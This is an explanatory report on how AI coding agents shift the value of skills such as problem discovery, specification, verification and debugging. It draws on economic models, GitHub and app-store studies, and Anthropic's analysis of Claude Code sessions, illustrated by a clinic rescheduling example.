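# Which Skills Gain Value as AI Coding Agents Take Over Implementation

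## From idea to working software: the tasks involved and what agents now do

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, writes and runs code, and works through a software task over many steps with little supervision. Coding agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and a growing share of it elsewhere. But writing code is only one of the tasks in making software. Somebody first has to find out what is worth building and describe it, and afterwards somebody has to check the result, fix it and get it to users. When one task becomes much easier, the skills behind the neighbouring tasks can gain or lose value, and which skills will gain value in software is still partly an open question.

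### The chain of tasks

The first task is problem discovery (sometimes called opportunity discovery), which means finding out which problems users or a business have that are worth solving. The next is specification, which means stating what is wanted, within what limits, and what counts as done, precisely enough for someone else to build it. Product managers, who decide what a software team should build and why, traditionally did both, usually with some help from designers and senior engineers. An engineer then did the implementation, turning the specification into working code.

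Verification means checking whether finished work does what it should, through tests, review or evidence from use. Engineers wrote tests for their own code, and a second engineer, the reviewer, read the code before it was added to the main program. Debugging means finding out why software doesn't work correctly and fixing the cause. This was usually done by whoever had written the code or whoever was on duty when it broke. Release, the last step, makes a finished version available to users.

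GitHub, where many developers store and discuss their code, records the middle of this chain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A developer takes on an "issue", a written description of a task, and works on it in a separate branch of the code, saving related changes together as "commits". When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes submitted for review. Colleagues inspect it, ask for revisions and eventually merge it. From time to time, the team packages the whole project as a release. Researchers can count all of these things, but much less of what happens earlier, because by the time an issue exists somebody has already decided that the problem deserves attention.

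Suppose a clinic wants fewer missed appointments. An agent could build the obvious remedy, text message reminders, in an afternoon. But the product manager first calls a few dozen patients who missed appointments and learns that most of them remembered. They had wanted to reschedule, couldn't get through to the front desk, and gave up. A reminder would tell these patients something they already know, so the problem worth solving is how hard it is to reschedule.

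The specification therefore requires a text message with a link the patient can use to pick another time. It allows at most two messages per appointment and none after eight in the evening, and it bars medical details from the text. For the work to count as done, a patient must be able to move an appointment without speaking to anyone, the old slot must become free for somebody else within a minute, and missed appointments must fall over a three-month trial. A computer can test the first two conditions in seconds, but the third requires the full trial with real patients.

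An agent writes the code and the tests pass, but in the first week some patients complain that they are getting twice as many messages as they should. Debugging starts with looking for what these patients have in common. All of them had moved an appointment. When a patient moves an appointment, the clinic's calendar system creates a new one and marks the old one as cancelled. The reminder program doesn't check for that mark, so it sends messages for both times. A hasty fix would block any second message to the same phone number on the same day. The complaints would stop, but some patients would receive only the reminder for the wrong time. The proper fix is to make the program check for cancellations.

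It is unclear whose mistake this was. The program kept to the limit of two messages per appointment, since the calendar recorded two appointments. Whoever wrote the specification had not thought about what "appointment" means after a change. Work on real software often returns to earlier tasks in this way, and a fault found in debugging may need to be corrected in the specification, or even in the choice of problem.

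Another task, unblocking, can come up at any stage. It means giving an agent the access, fact, decision or redirection it needs to continue. In the clinic's case, the agent can do nothing useful until someone with the authority to do so gives it access to the calendar system. Later, it may need to be told that one of the doctors still keeps a paper diary, or need someone to decide whether patients may change an appointment on the same day. Or it may have started building a new calendar and need someone to point it back to the existing one. Human engineers got stuck on such things too, but they mostly sorted them out by asking around.

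### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

AI was first used in the middle of this chain, to write code, and has since spread to the tasks before and after it. GitHub Copilot, the first widely adopted tool, appeared in June 2022 as autocomplete that suggested the next stretch of code while the developer typed. After ChatGPT launched that November, developers also began to ask chatbots for short pieces of code and paste in the answers. In early 2025, agents arrived that could edit several files, run the program and correct their own mistakes while the developer watched and approved. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that can be assigned an issue like a colleague, works on a remote machine, runs the tests and submits a draft pull request. Demirer and colleagues, who give this history, add that the line between supervised and autonomous agents has since blurred because the same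 tool can often work either way.

Coding agents now complete longer tasks with less direction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best Claude model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete twelve-hour tasks. Anthropic compares the change to a career in which a junior employee is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude now does much of the mid-level work, and people at the company still set the goal but no longer have to specify the method. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs on Anthropic's computers, an engineer gave Claude access and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found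 the single setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days.

Anthropic's code shows how quickly AI took over implementation. Before the company released its agent Claude Code in preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into Anthropic's main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), citing Anthropic's October securities filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. According to the filing, the average amount of code per engineer per day in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

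Producing 45 times as much code does not imply producing 45 times as much software. Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and did not say how much of the code reaches users without human edits. Earlier in the year, when the multiple was eight, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

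Elsewhere the share is lower but still large. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, all of it subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The toolmaker JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July, and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week and 68% every day. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) examines how much of their code these developers leave to agents, and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) gives the survey's figure as 47%. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

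Developers also use agents for work other than implementation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described having agents draft and check product requirements documents, build whole features, debug, and analyse logs. On large commercial systems, however, they usually handed over only small, well-bounded jobs that an agent finishes in about a minute. These jobs are far smaller than twelve-hour tasks, which suggests that companies still let agents do much less than they can.

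### Three meanings of "value"

People who say that debugging or product sense is becoming "more valuable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The simplest measure is the share of working time that a skill takes up. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers spent about 29% of a normal week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study in which 484 Microsoft developers spent 11% of the week coding and wanted to spend 20%, and a survey in which the share exceeds 60% when "coding" includes related work such as debugging. Under any narrow definition of coding, developers spent most of the week on other work even before agents took over much of the coding.

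AI changes how developers divide their time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used labelled screen recordings of developers working on 74 issues. When allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing the output and waiting. The tools in that trial are now long out of date, but reviewing is still demanding. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half the respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated five or more supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

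A skill can take up many hours, however, without producing much. A second meaning of value is how much more output a little more of the skill would yield, which economists call its marginal product. If the clinic's agent finishes a change in an hour and the change then waits two days for a reviewer, another hour of coding only lengthens the queue, while another hour of reviewing brings the release closer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in 718 firms, using 300 million recorded work events, from code changes to calendar entries. After firms adopted agents, coding productivity rose, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output.

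The third meaning is what employers pay. Pay depends partly on marginal product, but also on how many people can do the work. If every engineer who used to write code can review it just as well, the clinic can hire a reviewer at the old salary however long the queue gets. The number of jobs is a separate question, because employment in a job can keep growing after one of its tasks is automated. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, illustrates this with bank tellers. When cash machines took over counting money, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and total teller employment kept rising for two decades while the work shifted towards talking to customers. It peaked in 2008, and online banking has probably hastened the decline since.

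So the three measures can easily move in different directions. If agents came to fix nine bugs in ten without help, but the tenth held up the release, debugging would take a smaller share of people's week, while an extra hour from someone good at it would be worth more than before. Whether that person's pay went up would depend on how many others could find the tenth bug, and on how soon an agent could.

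### Before the code or after it

In *The Agent-Era Career*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) leans towards the view that as code becomes easier to produce, the skills needed before and after implementation both gain value. He argues that solving problems has become easy and that choosing which ones to solve is now the scarce skill, which puts the bottleneck at the start of the process. He also treats specification and verification as distinct skills, expects verification always to be a bottleneck, and leaves people the last 30% of a feature, including the debugging of awkward cases. Osmani bases this career advice on experience and offers no measurements for it.

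"Neither" is also a serious possibility. Agents already do work that comes before and after implementation, such as drafting a requirements document and tracing a crash to one obscure setting. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, but says this judgement may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.

The broadest data so far show that something other than code is now in short supply, but not what it is. Demirer and colleagues estimate that, among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, adopting all three generations of tools raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process, such as review, which supports the case for the skills used at that stage. But they also studied four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps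 has generally risen since mid-2025, and found no increase in how much people use new apps in their first three months. They suggest that either the additional apps are poor or users are slow to find and adopt them. Poor apps could be ones that work badly, which better checking and debugging would have improved, or ones that work well but solve a problem hardly anyone had.

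## Why cheaper coding makes some other skills more valuable

A tool is a substitute for a skill if it makes the skill less valuable, and a complement if it makes the skill more valuable. A coding agent can be a substitute for some skills and a complement to others. At the clinic, it removes most of the advantage of writing calendar code quickly. But it may make the product manager's phone calls to patients more valuable, because an agent can turn what she learns into working software by the next day. The size of these effects depends on how the tasks fit together, which economists have modelled in several ways.

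### Spotting, building and judging

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a person who keeps improving a piece of work until they can think of nothing more to improve. It divides the person's ability into three parts. Implementation skill (s) is how much a given effort achieves in carrying out an improvement. Opportunity judgment (γ) is the probability of spotting something worth starting or improving in a given round. Payoff judgment (α) is the probability of knowing what to do with a result, such as which treatment fits a diagnosis or whether a finished text does its job.

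The simplest version leaves α aside. Whenever the person spots an opportunity, they carry it out and gain M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of the effort. Then they look again, with the same chance γ of spotting something else. If V stands for the expected value of the whole process,

V = γ(M + V)

because with probability γ the person gains M and may continue, and otherwise the process stops. Collecting the terms in V gives

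V = γM / (1 − γ)

A product manager with a γ of 0.5 finds one worthwhile improvement on average before running out of ideas, so V equals M. Another with a γ of 0.8 finds four, so V equals 4M. The second product manager's greater skill at finding problems is worth 3M. Suppose an agent doubles M by making every improvement cheaper to build. In terms of the old M, the first product manager produces 2M and the second 8M. The same difference in skill is now worth 6M, twice as much as before.

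The curve is also steep at the top. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds another 5M, more than going from 0.5 to 0.8, because each improvement found gives another chance to look for the next one.

Implementation skill goes the other way. In the model, a cognitive tool makes success likelier or cheaper at any level of effort, and it also makes further effort less worthwhile. People therefore put in less effort and still come out ahead. To see who benefits most, Agrawal and colleagues use a specific case in which the chance of success is √(se + θ), where e is effort, θ (theta) is the quality of the tool, and each unit of effort costs one unit of value. If Δ is what a successful improvement is worth, the best choice of effort yields

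M = α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s

The first term is what the person would achieve without the tool, and it grows with skill. The second is what the tool adds. Somebody with half the implementation skill gets twice the boost, because the tool saves effort and the less skilled person needs more effort to get the same result.

The tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable, because γ multiplies M and the tool always raises M. Payoff judgment has value only when an implementation succeeds, so the tool makes it more valuable only if work succeeds more often with the tool. That may not happen, because people also reduce their effort. A developer who used to test every change carefully may start accepting the agent's changes after a glance, which can cancel out the gain from the tool. In the square-root case, the two effects cancel exactly. In another example, where AI helps a doctor with a diagnosis,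 Agrawal and colleagues prove that accuracy rises even though the doctor puts in less effort. The AI is then worth more to a doctor who knows which treatment to give.

These opposing effects can make inequality fall and then rise as the tool improves. Suppose αΔ is 2, and one developer has an s of 1 and a γ of 0.5, while another is half as good at implementation but has a γ of 0.6. Without a tool, the first produces 1 and the second 0.75. When the tool's quality reaches 0.125, both produce 1.125. At 0.25, the first produces 1.25 and the second 1.5. Agrawal and colleagues find the same fall and rise across a whole workforce if people differ enough in implementation skill relative to opportunity judgment. If everyone implements equally well, a better tool widens the gaps from the start.

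They think the evidence on AI so far mostly comes from the first phase. In call centres, and among programmers with early coding assistants, the less experienced workers gained most. Hardly any studies measure the three abilities separately. The closest study they cite is an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. These results fit the model well if clarity counts as implementation and the rest as judgment, but that is a generous way to classify them.

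### When the agent has ideas as well

The formula for V treats γ as fixed, though Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a tool might improve opportunity judgment directly. A fixed γ is reasonable for design software, which draws what the designer asks for. It is less reasonable for coding agents, because they can suggest features and, in some settings, choose what to try next.

How this affects the value of human discovery depends on whether the agent's ideas are new to people who are already good at it. Suppose the agent's suggestions raise the weaker product manager from 0.5 to 0.75, but the stronger one would have noticed all of them anyway and stays at 0.8. The difference between the two then falls from 3M to M. Even if the agent also doubles M, the stronger manager's advantage is only 2M in the old terms, down from 3M.

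Suppose instead that the agent catches half of whatever each product manager misses. The weaker one again reaches 0.75, while the stronger one reaches 0.9. Their values are now 3M and 9M, so the difference has doubled to 6M, or 12M if M also doubles. The claim that tools always complement opportunity judgment therefore holds for a tool that only builds. An agent that also looks for problems could either remove most of the premium on skill at finding them or multiply it.

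Agrawal and colleagues also compare full automation with a person using a tool. They argue that automation requires people to fix their judgment in advance, in rules or training data, so the machine will miss some opportunities that a person would have seen. Small losses of this kind compound. If a machine spots opportunities 10% less often than a person with a γ of 0.8, its γ is 0.72 and the value of the process drops from 4M to about 2.6M, a loss of 36%. Because better tools also make the person more productive, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that improving the tools may make full automation less attractive.

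That conclusion depends on defining automated judgment as something that can at best equal a person's and cannot adapt during the task. But agents do revise their plans as they work, and a new model may well improve both the tool and the judgment. The argument is more useful as an account of specification. Someone who specifies that a patient must be able to move an appointment without speaking to anyone is exercising payoff judgment before the work begins. That person faces the same difficulty, because they have to decide what a good result is before seeing one.

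### Debugging in the model

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb do not say where debugging belongs, but it seems to fall under two of their headings. Part of it is implementation. At the clinic, somebody has to reproduce the double reminders, search the records for what the affected patients have in common, and change the program so that it checks for cancellations. An agent that does this work replaces the skill it requires, just as it replaces skill in writing the program.

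The other part looks like payoff judgment. Somebody has to know that two calendar entries are a single appointment to the patient, so the second message is a fault. They also have to see that blocking repeat messages would be a bad fix, even though it would stop the complaints. If this reading is right, agents lower the value of tracing faults and writing patches, while the value of recognising a wrong result could rise or fall. Someone who is good at tracing and patching but poor at recognising wrong results would lose out, even if debugging as a whole became more important.

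The model also leaves out the possibility that a faster agent produces more work than anybody has time to check, because only γ determines how many improvements people attempt. This possibility matters a great deal for debugging, and studying it requires a model in which the output of one stage can pile up waiting for the next.

### Weak links

A weak link is the stage of a production chain that limits total output however productive the other stages become. Economists describe how tightly the stages depend on each other with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity well below 1, each input is of little use without the other. For an elasticity of 0.25, one version of the relationship is

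Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished software, X is code and H is human effort on everything else. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 is −3. The equal weights of one half are only illustrative. Raising a large number to the power of −3 makes it tiny, so the plentiful input almost drops out of the sum and the scarce one determines the result.

When X and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If agents raise X to 10, the code term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0005, the sum becomes 0.5005, and Y rises to 1.26. Ten times as much code therefore raises output by 26%. Most of that gain comes from the first doubling of code, which alone adds 21%. Doubling X from 10 to 20 adds about 0.03%.

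Human effort, by contrast, becomes more productive after the agents arrive. Before they arrive, doubling H also adds 21% to Y. Afterwards, doubling H raises Y from 1.26 to 2.51, an increase of almost 100%. The same additional effort now yields about six times as much additional output.

The 26% is close to the ceiling, the most that output could rise even with unlimited code. Demirer and colleagues calculate how this ceiling varies with the elasticity when the weights are equal. Unlimited code would double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. The potential gain from more code therefore depends heavily on whether the true elasticity is nearer to 0.25 or 0.75.

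The gain in output also depends on whether engineers move hours from coding to other work. The calculation keeps H at 1, which assumes they spend as many hours writing code as before. Suppose an engineer has two hours and used to spend one on code and one on everything else. With an agent that makes coding ten times faster, the best division is about 18 minutes on code and an hour and 42 minutes on the rest. Output then roughly doubles, compared with a 26% increase from keeping the original split. This assumes that an hour moved out of coding is as productive as any other hour of reviewing or releasing software, which will be true of only some engineers.

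Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this movement of time in *O-Ring Automation*, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so a single badly done task can ruin the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. The economist Alex Imas works through the mathematics in a blog post, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If a job has four equal tasks, quality is proportional to the time spent, and a machine does one task as well as the worker did, each remaining task gets a third more time and total output becomes 2.37 times as large. Output would rise even if the machine did its task only half as well as the worker had.

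Both models assume that a firm can hand over one task and leave the next to a person. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider AI that carries out several consecutive steps, and show that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever has the comparative advantage in it can fail. At the clinic, the product manager may be better than the agent at choosing test cases. But if the agent has to wait for her between writing the code and repairing it, the clinic may prefer to let the agent choose them. Firms can therefore stop using a human skill even when no machine is better at it, because it is needed between two steps that machines do well.

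### What developers on GitHub shipped

Weak links would explain why Demirer and colleagues found that commits on GitHub rose much more than releases. Their figures come from a matched event study. For each of the more than 100,000 developers who began using an AI tool, they looked for a similar developer who never adopted it. The match had to have a similar level of activity over the previous 12 weeks and a pull request opened on the corresponding date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have used AI in private. They compared each pair weekly, from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after.

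People tend to start using new tools when they are about to be busy, which could make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine. Commits jumped after people adopted either product and then fell back, leaving no lasting gain for GitHub Pro and a gain of about 23% for Docker. Among users of supervised agents, the gain settled at 109%. Busy periods may explain some of that gain, but probably not most of it.

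The estimated increases shrink at almost every step towards finished software. This table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output. The figures for autonomous agents count only work that the agents themselves submitted.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
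| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | none possible |

The columns add up to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Autonomous agents add nothing to the release total because they could not publish releases themselves.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete column alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any increase at a later stage must have come through all the stages in between. They started from the 228% rise in lines of code and searched for the elasticity that best reproduced the other five figures. The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25, with a weight of 0.75 on the output of the previous stage and 0.25 on the human effort added at each stage. These values imply about 9% more releases, close to the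 10% observed.

They also imply that unlimited code would raise releases by little more than 9%, because the code would still have to pass through five stages of unchanged human effort. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they must have done more than write code faster. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same from the middle of the table, where these agents did far better than the autocomplete pattern predicts. They think the bottleneck is moving towards release as the tools improve, and that the gap between code and finished software may narrow.

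The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate. It comes from fitting two parameters to five data points from a 2022 tool, and it assumes that every stage works alike and that people do not reallocate their time. Demirer and colleagues call their production model highly stylised and the evidence from this exercise suggestive. That evidence supports an elasticity well below 1, but little more.

The 30% figure is the most informative one for judging which skills gain value. If a lack of code had been limiting releases, they would have risen much more, so the bottleneck probably lies in the work between a finished change and a published version, such as reviewing, merging and preparing the release. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends that firms make teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. He adds that AI can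 also clear some of these bottlenecks, as long as technical or institutional knowledge does not define the process.

The release estimates call for caution because releases have no standard size, and a team that publishes once a month may put more into each version. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, so the estimates rest on a minority of the sample. They also range from 29% for people who adopted Claude Code to roughly zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or the supervised version of GitHub's agent.

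Developers worked on 50% more projects but made 180% more commits, so much of the additional code went into projects they already had. They may have lacked time for more projects, or ideas that justified starting one. The study's chain begins with lines of code, so it cannot directly measure a shortage of good problems.

### More apps, no more use

The app marketplaces come closer to showing whether the additional software was worth building. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Play Store, after years of decline, recovered modestly from 42,000 new apps a month to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

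Demirer and colleagues then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. The total was flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling for Chrome, where it had already been in decline. More of the new apps also failed to find a small audience. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

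If the trouble is that people chose the wrong products to build, the ability to find a problem that users actually have has become scarcer relative to code, as the γ model would suggest. Cheaper coding may have contributed to this by leading people to build things they wouldn't have bothered to build before. If the trouble is slow uptake, the scarce skill is closer to marketing, because more apps are competing for the same limited space in search rankings and recommendations. Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they had barely a year of data from after supervised agents became common.

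### Why a more valuable skill may not pay more

Even if another hour of careful review adds twice as much output as it used to, the reviewer's pay still depends on how many other people could do the job, and automation can change that number too. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. When machines take the easier tasks, fewer people qualify for the hard ones that remain, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the hard tasks instead lets more people qualify, which lowers pay and raises employment.

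Autor and Thompson's main example compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks in the United States. Computers took over routine work in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same tendency across 303 occupations.

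Writing code can be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. A senior engineer who hands it to an agent still handles architecture, difficult bugs and review, so this job may change as the accounting clerk's did. A nurse who knows why patients miss appointments may have been unable to build anything because she couldn't code. Once agents can write the code, many more people can compete to make small programs for clinics. Nurses' knowledge of clinics may then be more productive than ever but still earn them little extra from software, because so many of them have it.

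Evidence that is not specific to software also suggests that pay can rise when machines take over part of a job. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) studied job advertisements after earlier waves of automation and found that employers asked for more detailed skills and raised their pay offers by 8.7%. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who found that wages were slightly higher after ChatGPT's launch for jobs whose lower-skill tasks AI could do.

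Whether firms need more or fewer workers also depends on demand for the product. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If a lower price brings in enough new customers, the firm hires more. The threshold is a price elasticity of demand of 1, where a price cut raises sales in the same proportion. If agents halve the labour needed to make a piece of software and its price also halves, firms need about 29% fewer hours of work at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 41% more at 1.5.

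Nobody knows where software as a whole lies on this scale. Use of new apps has been flat, but that may not mean people already have most of the apps they want. Many apps are free, so lower production costs can't reduce their price much, and app stores don't include the programs that companies write for themselves. A clinic that can't afford its own rescheduling system might well buy one at a tenth of the cost.

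High pay can also attract automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms automate first where workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, which removes the premium and deepens the workers' losses. A bottleneck skill that commands a premium is an obvious target. Imas reaches a similar result by counting tasks. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's twenty tasks saves little, because it still needs the worker for the other nineteen, but spending the same amount to automate the last remaining task saves the whole salary. A skill can therefore gain value each time a machine takes over one of the tasks around it, until it is the only one left and the firm has a strong reason to automate it too.

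## How decisions and tasks are now divided between people and coding agents

A person who hands implementation to an agent still has choices to make before, during and after the work. Session records show which choices the person makes and which the agent makes, and suggest what kinds of knowledge help. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that roughly 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026.

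All of these sessions were interactive. The person gave an instruction, Claude worked on it and reported back, and the person replied. A typical session had about four such rounds. Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than a hundred.

A model read each transcript and classified the session by its main purpose, using nine kinds of work. Over the whole period, 25% of sessions were for writing new code, 26% for fixing broken code, and 5% for testing or directing other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it. The rest were for planning a change or understanding an existing system (14%) and for analysing data or writing documents (13%).

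Anthropic checked these labels against automatic records of whether any code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. But fixing and writing code both change it, so the check can't confirm that the model told them apart.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

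At the clinic, limiting messages to two per appointment would count as a planning decision, and choosing which file stores the message count would be an execution decision. So "planning" here covers most of what goes into a specification but much less of problem discovery. The clinic's most important decision, to make rescheduling easier instead of sending more reminders, came out of phone calls before anyone opened a session. A transcript would show it only as an instruction, one decision among many.

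Claude made the other 30% of planning decisions, a large share given that these include deciding when the work is finished. It took about 16 actions per instruction when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions. So people who hand over the planning leave the agent alone for longer, though they may do this mainly on tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

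People's follow-up requests may also change when they use an agent. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with almost the same request to Perplexity's search product and to its agent, Computer. The agent worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. A larger share of the follow-up requests to the agent were to check or extend the result. These were general office and research tasks, but developers who use coding agents have reported a similar shift from producing work to reviewing it.

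Anthropic's 70% figure excludes non-interactive use, where an agent runs without a person replying to it. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. Including it would probably lower people's share of both kinds of decision.

### What expertise adds

Claude also rated how well each person seemed to know the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based this on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert by stating exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catching the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language rates as a beginner.

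Anthropic calls this quality domain expertise. The term usually means working knowledge of the field the software serves, such as accounting or medicine, rather than skill in coding. Anthropic's rating is broader, since one of its examples of an expert is someone who knows the program's existing code deeply. The results therefore can't show whether knowing accounting helps more than knowing the accounting program's code.

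Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards, so it judged success from the transcript as well. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was also hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a matching commit. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained strong evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or an unhappy user. The percentages below compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and people in the same broad occupational group.

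| Outcome | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15 | 28–33 (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77 | 91–92 (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4 | 15 (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60 | 80–81 (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19 | 5–7 (everyone else) |

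Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. People with a working grasp of the task do nearly as well as those who have mastered it. This is good for users, but it may make it harder for experts to be paid for their mastery, because many more people have a working grasp.

Expertise makes the largest proportional difference when something goes wrong. Experts reach verified success a little over twice as often as novices across all sessions, and nearly four times as often in sessions that hit trouble. This is the closest the data come to measuring the value of debugging and unblocking, and it suggests that knowing the task helps people get an agent working again. The comparison is imperfect because pushing back on a wrong answer can count as evidence of both trouble and expertise, so the trouble experts hit may be milder than the trouble novices hit.

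The same difficulty affects all the results, because the ratings of expertise and success come from one transcript. Someone who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert for asking, and passing tests then provide the evidence for a verified success. This could produce part of the gap in verified success even if expertise made no difference to the quality of the work. The looser measure does not require such evidence, and by that measure novices still failed outright in 23% of sessions, against 8 or 9% for people rated intermediate or higher. A real effect is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. Testing people's knowledge before the session and having someone else assess the finished work would settle the question.

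Experts also got more work out of each instruction. In typical novice sessions, an instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. But experts also do different tasks. Each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more words after controlling for the kind of work, its value, the month, the occupation and the model family. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more words, well short of the raw difference.

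### Coding as a profession

Whether someone codes for a living mattered less than their rated expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The two groups reached at least partial success at almost the same rate, 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. Anthropic suggests that experience managing people may carry over to directing an agent. It adds that managers may simply be more likely to write that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

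A model inferred these occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents people referred to, and succeeded in about 70% of sessions. It had instructions not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to flag missing contract clauses would count under legal occupations.

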